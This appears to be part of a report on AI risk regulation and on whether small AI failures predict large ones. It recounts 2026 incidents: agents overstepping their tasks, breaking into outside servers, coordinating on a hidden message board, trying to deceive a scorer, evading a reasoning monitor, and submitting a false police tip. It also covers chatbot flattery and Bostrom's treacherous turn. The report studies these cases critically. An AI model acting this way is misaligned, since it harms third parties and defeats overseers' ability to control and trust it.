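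Here the threshold is (0.95 / 0.05) × (1 / 9), or about 2.1. Wrongly allowing the product causes a net loss of 9, because the loss of 10 comes with a benefit of 1. The warning is six times as likely when the hazard is real as when it isn't, so it passes easily. It would still pass if it appeared in a quarter of safe products. Scientists would ordinarily want much better evidence before announcing a hazard, and they could be right to wait for it even if an official was right to act. Kaivanto regards the weak precautionary principle as a patch for this mismatch between the fixed standards scientists use and the consequences governments have to weigh.

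Besides deploying or giving up, the developer could run a small trial first. Assume that the trial does no harm and always shows whether the product is safe, but that the delay reduces the benefit by 0.2. The developer then gets 0.8 from deploying a safe product, or nothing if the product is unsafe and has to be dropped. The trial is therefore worth 0.8 × (1 − *p*), which is 0.76 before the warning and 0.61 after it.

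| Choice | Before the warning (*p* = 5%) | After the warning (*p* = 24%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once | 0.50 | −1.40 |
| Trial that reveals the truth | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Trial that teaches nothing | 0.30 | 0 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

The trial is the best choice in both columns. Deploying at once is better only if *p* is below about 2.2 percent, so people who disagree about whether the danger is 5 percent or 50 percent should still agree on a trial like this. Maximin also allows it, since the worst result of the trial is no worse than never deploying. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* uses the same reasoning to propose running more small experiments while any damage can still be limited, instead of pausing AI development.

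But the trial is valuable only because of what people learn from it. If it teaches nothing, the developer faces the same decision as before, with a smaller benefit. Before the warning, the developer would still deploy, expecting 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is less than from deploying at once. After the warning, the developer would still expect a loss from deploying and would give up, so the trial would be worth nothing.

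Real trials fall somewhere in between. Suppose a trial never condemns a safe product but misses some hazardous ones. After the warning, it is worth running only if it catches at least 73 percent of hazards, because with a worse trial even a clean result would leave too much risk to justify deployment. Before the warning, it has to catch only about 44 percent to be better than deploying at once. A warning therefore raises the standard a trial has to meet, which is a problem if the developer plans to respond by repeating a test that has already missed the hazard. *Do small AI failures predict large ones?* considers how informative AI trials are.

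### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers from 1974 explained why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness area when people might later learn that preserving it was worth more than they had thought. If they preserve it now, they can still develop it later, but development cannot be undone. Preserving it therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call *option value* (Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value). In the other paper, Claude Henry showed that people who replace an uncertain future with its average, and ignore what they will learn, choose the irreversible option too often.

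In the table, a developer who forgot that the trial would produce information would value the trial at 0.3 before the warning. That is less than the 0.5 from deploying at once, so the developer would deploy. Counting the information raises the trial's value to 0.76. The difference of 0.46 is the option value.

The case for acting on weak evidence depends on the deployment being hard to undo. Suppose instead that the developer could withdraw the product at the first sign of harm, so that a real hazard produced a net loss of only 0.5. Then deploying at once would be worth 0.76 − 0.12 = 0.64 even after the warning, slightly more than the trial. The deployment would in effect be the trial, without the delay. This is the strongest case for releasing products and fixing them later, but it fails for leaded petrol because nobody could withdraw the lead already in the soil.

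Precaution can also be hard to undo. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) explains that pollution that stays in the environment is a reason to act early. But companies cannot recover the money they spend on pollution controls, a *sunk cost*, which is a reason to wait until it is clear that the controls are needed.

Suppose the developer in the illustration could build a safeguard for 0.5 that would remove the hazard completely. Building it immediately after the warning and then deploying is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Running the trial first and building the safeguard only if the hazard is real is worth about 0.68, because three times out of four the developer doesn't need to build it. Option value favours the trial here too, but this time it is a reason not to take an expensive precaution immediately. By this standard, the worst precautions are those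 that are hard to reverse, such as dismantling a reactor.

More uncertainty does not always justify more caution. Christian Gollier and two colleagues studied pollution that accumulates while people wait for better science. Kaivanto reports their finding that greater scientific uncertainty justifies cutting emissions early only under certain conditions. Better information later makes it easier to avoid the worst outcomes, so people may feel less need to hold back now. One sufficient condition for cutting early is that people's "prudence", the strength of their urge to save when the future looks riskier, is at least twice their aversion to risk. With the formula economists most often use for people's preferences, this holds only if the coefficient of risk aversion is at most 1, and many estimates are higher.

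A government may be right to act even when there is no option value. Even if no trial is possible and nobody expects the science to improve, the developer in the illustration should not deploy after the warning, because the expected loss is greater than the benefit.

### What nobody can measure for AI

For AI, nobody can measure the 5 percent in the illustration. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. The survey is useful evidence of what researchers believe, but it does not measure how often such catastrophes happen.

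The reliability of the warning is just as uncertain. To know that a sign appears in 60 percent of hazardous systems and 10 percent of safe ones, researchers would need to study many systems already known to be hazardous and many known to be safe. The record of false alarms about other technologies cannot provide these numbers.

The loss could be anything from a fraud to the end of humanity, and the conclusion depends on its size. If the loss were 4 instead of 10, deployment would be worthwhile up to a 25 percent chance of the hazard, and the warning would not quite justify stopping it. If the loss were 100, anything above 1 percent would be too much. Amodio describes the extreme case as a "zero-infinity" risk, in which the probability is close to zero and the damage is too large to measure. If someone treats the loss as infinite, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every possible benefit.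 But a tiny chance that a ban would lead to extinction also counts infinitely, so this reasoning rules out both deployment and the ban, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes.

General-purpose systems add another difficulty. Kaivanto's method requires a list of what could go wrong if a regulator allows a system and what people would lose if the regulator blocks it. Such a list is feasible for software that reads X-rays, but not for a model that people can use for almost anything, including things its developer never considered. Kaivanto concludes that his case for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies test new products on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, does not extend to general-purpose models.

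Not everyone will accept the same estimates, because developers, their critics and the people whose jobs are at stake have reasons to disagree about how bad each kind of error would be. If they also distrust the tests, they gain nothing by waiting for the results. Kaivanto shows that the middle option of waiting and monitoring then disappears. Each group acts on its own view of which error would be worse, so one demands a ban while another wants no restrictions.

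Some of the numbers are easier to estimate. A developer can work out roughly how much revenue a month's delay would cost, though not how the delay would affect the public or how much a competitor would gain. It can also plant known faults in a model and count how many a trial finds. The result would probably be too optimistic, because planted faults may be easier to find than those nobody has thought of. But if a trial missed half of even the planted faults, it would be a poor reason to go ahead after a warning.

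## What early harms has AI produced so far?

Nobody knows how often AI systems cause harm, because the public record depends on what journalists notice and what companies choose to disclose. That record includes fraud, dangerous advice from chatbots and, in 2026, a series of break-ins by AI agents. The break-ins seem to have done little lasting damage, but the companies running the agents often took weeks or months to notice them.

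### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of press reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Volunteers submit reports, and editors group those about the same event under one numbered entry. Entry numbers had reached 1633 by August 2026. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

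The OECD runs a monitor that also works from news reports but relies more on software. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), its entry on break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models, has an AI-generated summary and a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official views. Following the OECD's definitions, the monitor lists hazards separately from incidents. For example, its entry *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026) classes an accidental leak of software code as a hazard.

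The rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Abraham, Chen and colleagues point out that such counts depend on the scale of deployment, reporting delays and press attention as well as the true rate of harm. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by more than a fifth, even though total incidents rose 55 percent.

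Entries also differ in how much harm they represent. One entry in the AI Incident Database, based on a single report, covers at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders, self-harm or sexualised depictions of minors. Another, about one Claude model breaking into one company, has 16 reports.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the database, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions. Abraham and colleagues borrowed a method from epidemiology that divides the history of a hazard into phases, as one might divide an outbreak. They inferred the phases for self-driving cars from the AI Incident Database alone, then compared them with the phases in the mandatory reports. They measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

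κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The kappa between the two sources was 0.062, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For example, if the sources would have agreed half the time by chance, this kappa means they actually agreed about 53 percent of the time.

This tested whether the database shows when a hazard enters a new phase; it did not measure what share of collisions is missing from the database. Experts who read the same entries could pick out turning points that did not show up in the statistics, so the entries contain useful information, but the yearly totals alone show very little of it.

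Most AI harms have no equivalent of the Californian reports. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The better evidence comes from close investigations of single cases. The most thorough so far is the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

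### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, though they could install software from a shared internal store.

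The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and 198 have never been solved by any model, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group.

On 8 July 2026, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave notes for other agents in the shared store. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had taken part in the attack. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing so they could run experiments for the group.

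The agents had quickly worked out how to produce valid flags without breaking into anything. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to pass this check by deception. OpenAI had never set it up, so the agents could have received full marks by simply submitting the flags.

This search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online, while METR thinks learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and on 11 July agents got into the company's servers. METR found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period soon joined in. They wrote in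 their reasoning that the activity was outside their task and unethical, but that it would help the group. At least one agent called it malicious and refused to take part.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level control over part of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards could not distinguish staff from attackers. The staff instead used a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events.

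Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had informed law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

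OpenAI found out about the attack because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They warned Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

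OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. On 8 May, during training, an agent that could not open the files it needed tried and failed to get onto the internet. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team saw one of them using a message board. The staff who let the test continue after the 27 June alert had also connected the activity to a message board. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared store, and an investigation then found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI replaced the store and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Its report says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. People at OpenAI had therefore seen the behaviour about eight weeks before the company connected its agents with the attack.

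OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models it had trained to be very persistent, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. For example, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and earned full credit. OpenAI had also relied on too few security barriers, and agents could use the shared store to get around them.

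METR also stresses the impossible tasks, and adds that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let some run for days, which made large joint projects possible. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, because OpenAI had agreed to a narrower set of questions. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes.

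A more serious limitation is that METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it made mistakes that took them some time to catch. METR could check the number of agents and the sequence of events against the message board, so those are probably about right, but its account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

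### Other incidents with AI agents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

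Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company while looking for a fictional one with a similar name. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to the AI Incident Database, and also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic later reran the model from earlier points in the same attack, it usually carried on, so the victims may have been lucky.

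Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January 2026. The company found it in August and disclosed it in September. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a related incident on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had used fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code, according to Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, again with the cybersecurity safeguards off.

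According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September that a swarm of its agents had taken over a small German wiki and used it as a message board. The company also disclosed that its agents had behaved in unintended ways on US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's site by agents that probably belonged to OpenAI.

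Anthropic published a further set of cases on 9 October. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It came across a police appeal about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip, but the police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

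Claude models had also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. All were incomplete, so officials processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Press reports disagree about the date. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the applications to August 2025, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates them to August 2026. The delay before disclosure was therefore either about two months or more than a year.

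| Event | Date | Known damage | Developer found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | Private code and data copied, servers rebuilt | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three Claude break-ins | From April 2026 | Data copied, records deleted, malicious package on 15 systems | Late July | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | Unauthorised access to outside systems | August | September |
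| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | None, because of a spam filter | 28 September | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May 2026 and a disputed August | None processed | Late September | 9 October |

### How worrying were the agents?

There is a fairly good case against making too much of these incidents. Nobody reported an injury or a large financial loss, and Anthropic says its October cases had "minimal real-world impact". The four Claude break-ins happened because people had mistakenly connected a test to the internet, and Anthropic believes none would have happened in a properly isolated test. The models had also been told to hack something. If someone enters a hacking competition, hears that everything on the network is part of the game and then damages a real company, they have made a mistake, but the organisers deserve much of the blame.

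The developers had also switched off safeguards that their customers' versions have. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that the models' tendency to attack outside their task could drop more than a hundredfold. Anthropic tested the filters it ships with one of its released models and concluded that they would have blocked all three break-ins it disclosed in July. Both companies were testing their own products, but the claims are plausible because these filters exist to stop hacking. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things".

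The agents still did things nobody had authorised, and not always because of a misunderstanding. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to use only one specified flaw, and they recognised that the attack was outside their task. A misconfigured test also cannot explain the AISI case, where the internet connection was intentional, or the false police tip, which came from a model that had not been told to hack anything.

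Anthropic has moved towards this view. In July it called the break-ins closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 attack to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about the harm it might do. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The test was designed to provoke this behaviour, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

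Prompt human intervention doesn't explain the small damage either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July had gone undetected until the company went back through its records. A later safeguard might also have missed the worst of them. When Anthropic tested new software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, the software missed the behaviour because of Mythos 5's claims about a simulation, though a separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen did catch it. A spam filter stopped the false tip from reaching detectives, and the visa applications failed because they were incomplete.

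It is also hard to say how common this behaviour is. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environment. The company's later search went some way towards an answer, but it relied largely on another Claude model to review the transcripts. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes the results will also appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't look. Whether such incidents make a much larger failure more likely is the subject of *Do small AI failures predict large ones?*

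### Slower harm to chatbot users

Some harm comes from finished products that the public uses every day, and misconfigured tests and missing safeguards cannot explain it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulsive ideas. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said beforehand that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because automated test results and feedback from trial users had been positive. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

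That same month Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. If the parents' account is right, this was a missed warning much like the alert of 27 June, because software detected the problem and nobody acted effectively on it.

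OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many suicidal users. But with so many of them, a small flaw in how the model responds could affect many people.

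Anthropic researchers studied a less acute harm by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, values or decisions. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* reports that the chatbot distorted users' view of reality about once in every 1,300 conversations, and that such harmful patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce more than 7,000 such cases daily. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they could not tell how many users acted on a false belief.

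Researchers have to follow users to find out whether chatbots leave them worse off. In 2025, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to it more.

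## Do small AI failures predict large ones?

Safety engineers have argued for almost a century about whether small accidents predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, the source of the accident triangle. He estimated that out of 330 accidents at work, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. If that ratio were fixed, a factory could prevent the major injury by preventing the harmless slips and near misses. Later evidence suggests that small accidents predict large ones mainly when they share a cause, and in AI the shared cause is often hard to find.

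### What became of the accident triangle

Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers, because his data are missing. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that the co-author of a later edition had only the earlier editions to work from. In the first edition, Heinrich claimed that all 330 accidents had the same cause. He then dropped this claim, and by the third edition he described the accidents as being of the same kind and involving the same person. He explained neither change. Read literally, his ratio implies that a builder who falls from the tenth floor has a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt.

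Heinrich's "major injury" was also less serious than it sounds. He meant any injury reported to an insurer or the state, which would include almost anything that needed more than first aid. Safety managers who use the triangle to forecast deaths are forecasting something he never measured.

Small and large injuries don't necessarily fall together either. Manuele compares American insurance claims from 1999 and 2003. In percentage terms, claims worth less than $2,000 fell about three times as much as those worth $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as larger ones. Some of the difference may come from reporting, since workers at a company that rewards low injury counts have a reason not to report a sprained wrist, but a broken back is too serious to hide. Either way, the number of small injuries was a poor guide to the number of serious ones.

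A low count can also reassure people who should be worried. James Howe, a former union safety official quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, said that some companies with award-winning injury rates had suffered some of the worst disasters of the previous decade. On 20 April 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to mark seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day of work. The rig exploded that evening, killing eleven people.

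One reason for the mismatch is that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious non-fatal ones and found that they differed in type and in contributing factors. The sample was small and contained no minor accidents. Other researchers have found that minor and fatal accidents have similar causes, so whether the causes differ may depend on the industry.

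The best data come from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. At first sight they did, for every kind of accident. But a big mine has more of everything, including deaths. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other kinds of accident, most of the effect vanished:

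| One more of these in a year | Multiplies the odds of a death next year by | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury that costs days of work | 1.10 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Injury that needs only treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Dangerous event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The last row covers events such as roof falls, floods and gas explosions that hurt nobody. The difference between 1.02 and 1.01 is too small for these data to prove that a roof fall is a better warning than a cut hand. Yorio and Moore think their results partly support a triangle, though its shape depended on how they grouped the injuries.

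An adjustment like the one for hours worked matters for AI too, because incident counts that ignore the amount of use have the same problem as the table's middle column.

Manuele keeps one part of Heinrich's idea. He thinks frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a high-energy source, such as a moving vehicle or a live wire. A cable fault that gives a worker a mild shock could have killed them, but a trip on a carpet usually could not.

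### Counting only events on the way to a disaster

Nuclear regulators look at each event separately and ask what else would have had to go wrong. Suppose that a plant loses its outside power. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and a pump that needs no electricity and fails one time in 20. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 50,000.

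If one generator was already broken that day, the chance rises to one in 1,000, which makes the event a "significant" precursor under the American rules. The loss of power is the same in both cases, but in the second the plant had much less protection left against reactor damage.

Most events reported by American nuclear plants turn out to be minor. The plants filed 165 reports in 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Staff screened out 141, analysed the other 24 and judged nine to be precursors. An inspection found a tenth. Since 1988, the NRC has also excluded automatic shutdowns in which all the safety equipment works, because they usually carry little risk.

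Even the precursors vary widely in risk. Of the 74 from 2015 to 2024, two losses of outside power account for about 65 percent of the total risk. A frightening event also doesn't always carry more risk than a dull one. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, and the fire brigade needed 41 minutes to put it out. Hunter puts the probability that it would have led to core damage at about six in a million. A failed gasket that let oil leak from a backup generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York falls in the same range, between one and ten in a million.

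Aviation investigators use a rougher test, which Desjardin describes in *Identification of serious incidents* for the International Civil Aviation Organization. They ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident, and then how many defences were left. The event counts as serious if few or no defences remained, or if only luck prevented a crash. If several remained, it may not count, even if it appears on the official list of examples. Hong Kong's air accident investigator, the AAIA, asks the same two questions.

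One of Desjardin's examples is an Airbus A320 approaching Paris in May 2022. The crew had the wrong air pressure setting, so they were flying lower than they thought. An alarm sounded and they broke off the approach close to the ground, without having seen the runway. Their second approach was also too low, and the alarm sounded again before they saw the runway and corrected their path. Nobody was hurt, but the same mistake could easily have led the crew to fly into the ground.

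These methods suggest that a small AI failure is evidence of a large one if the same cause could produce both, and stronger evidence if little else would have prevented the large one. The Claude break-ins of 2026, for instance, had more than one cause. People had left the tests connected to the internet, which is weak evidence of risk at companies that don't make that mistake. But Claude Mythos 5 also tended to carry on despite signs that its targets were real, and that tendency could do harm in work unrelated to hacking tests.

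AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC's plant models, so they cannot calculate how close an incident came to a catastrophe. But they can restart a model from a saved point in an incident, change one detail and run it again hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a reactor or an aircrew. If the behaviour continues when researchers remove the impossible task or the instruction to hack, its cause is probably in the model, and if it stops, the set-up was at least part of the cause.

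### What ten thousand clean trials allow

Wide deployment can turn a failure that nobody saw in testing into a daily event. Suppose that a developer gives an agent 10,000 trial tasks and it never fails. Let *p* be the true chance of failure on each task. The chance of a perfect result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that the trial leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

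(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 in 10,000.

If an AI agent completes 10,000 trial tasks without a failure, the 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* trials without a failure the limit is about 3/*n*. If people then give the agent 100 million tasks a day, up to about 30,000 failures a day would still be consistent with the trial result.

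| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still possible | Failures a day at 100 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But even at a rate of one in a million, public use would produce about 100 failures a day, while 10,000 trials would have only about a 1 percent chance of producing one. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure, which equals three days of full public use.

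The calculation is also generous to the developer, because it assumes that the trial tasks resemble real ones and that somebody would notice a failure. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool whose tests did not resemble real use. The company Epic sold it to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting that somebody else had spotted the sepsis. More trials on the same records would not have exposed the mistake.

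A large number of small failures also doesn't amount to a catastrophe. If a service fails 30,000 times a day and each failure wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, people lose 5,000 hours a day. That is a serious loss, but a different kind of harm from an attack on a power grid. If one failure in a million did severe damage, the service would have a severe failure about once a month. Nobody knows that proportion for AI, and assuming it is fixed would repeat Heinrich's mistake.

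### When many copies fail together

Copies of one AI model have the same trained parameters, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Their failures are therefore less independent than those of drivers on different roads, although this section has so far treated failures as separate accidents.

Suppose a bank has three AI systems check each payment for fraud, and each misses 5 percent of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are independent, one fraudulent payment in 8,000 will get past all three. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, it could be one in 20. The bank would think it had three defences when it had only one. In the nuclear example, contaminated fuel that stopped both generators would have the same effect.

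Narayanan and Kapoor point to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They argue that when many products depend on one AI model, an attacker who finds a weakness in the model can use it against all of them. Failures in ordinary software can also spread quickly without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a few hours, and airlines had to cancel flights and hospitals had to cancel appointments.

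The direct evidence about AI models is more limited. Andy Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that strings of apparent nonsense they had designed to make small open models answer harmful requests often worked on ChatGPT too, but hardly ever on Claude. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if their mistakes were random. The larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when different companies had built them, so buying from several suppliers may give less protection than it seems to.

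These studies measured wrong answers and successful tricks, but agents could fail together in other ways. Agents can also influence one another, as they did on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

However, correlation between copies of a model makes one small failure more informative. We learn little about other drivers when one runs a red light, but if one copy of a model deletes files it had no permission to touch, every other copy with the same instructions and permissions might do the same. Correlation also makes repairs easier, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can correct every copy at once.

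### Why early failures might mislead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known argument against trusting early experience. He imagines years in which driverless trucks occasionally crash into oncoming traffic or military drones fire on civilians. Investigators blame the software's poor judgement, engineers make it smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude, with plenty of data to support them, that smarter AI is safer. Then one team builds a system with general intelligence and tests it in isolation, where it cooperates better as it gets smarter, but it turns against them after they release it.

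Bostrom uses the term *treacherous turn* for an AI system that behaves well until its developers can no longer change it or switch it off, then pursues a goal they would not accept. This requires only that the system has such a goal and understands that its developers could intervene. Its best strategy would then be to behave well until they can't. A safe system would also behave well, so if both are equally likely to pass a test, a pass doesn't help tell them apart.

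In Bostrom's story, the early crashes happened because the AI systems were incompetent, and making them more intelligent fixed that problem. The takeover happened because an AI had a goal that became more dangerous as its intelligence increased. Because the causes differed, the crashes were not precursors of the takeover by the test from nuclear power and aviation.

Fixing visible failures can also change which ones are left. Suppose that 100 models have a serious fault, and that 90 of them show it in tests while the other ten show it only when nobody is checking. If a developer repairs 81 of the 90, test failures fall by 90 percent, but tests miss the fault in ten of the 19 models that still have it. Training away a visible symptom can also hide a fault without removing it. Tall chimneys had a loosely similar effect, though the comparison isn't Bostrom's. They cleaned the air near power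 stations, but the sulphur fell elsewhere.

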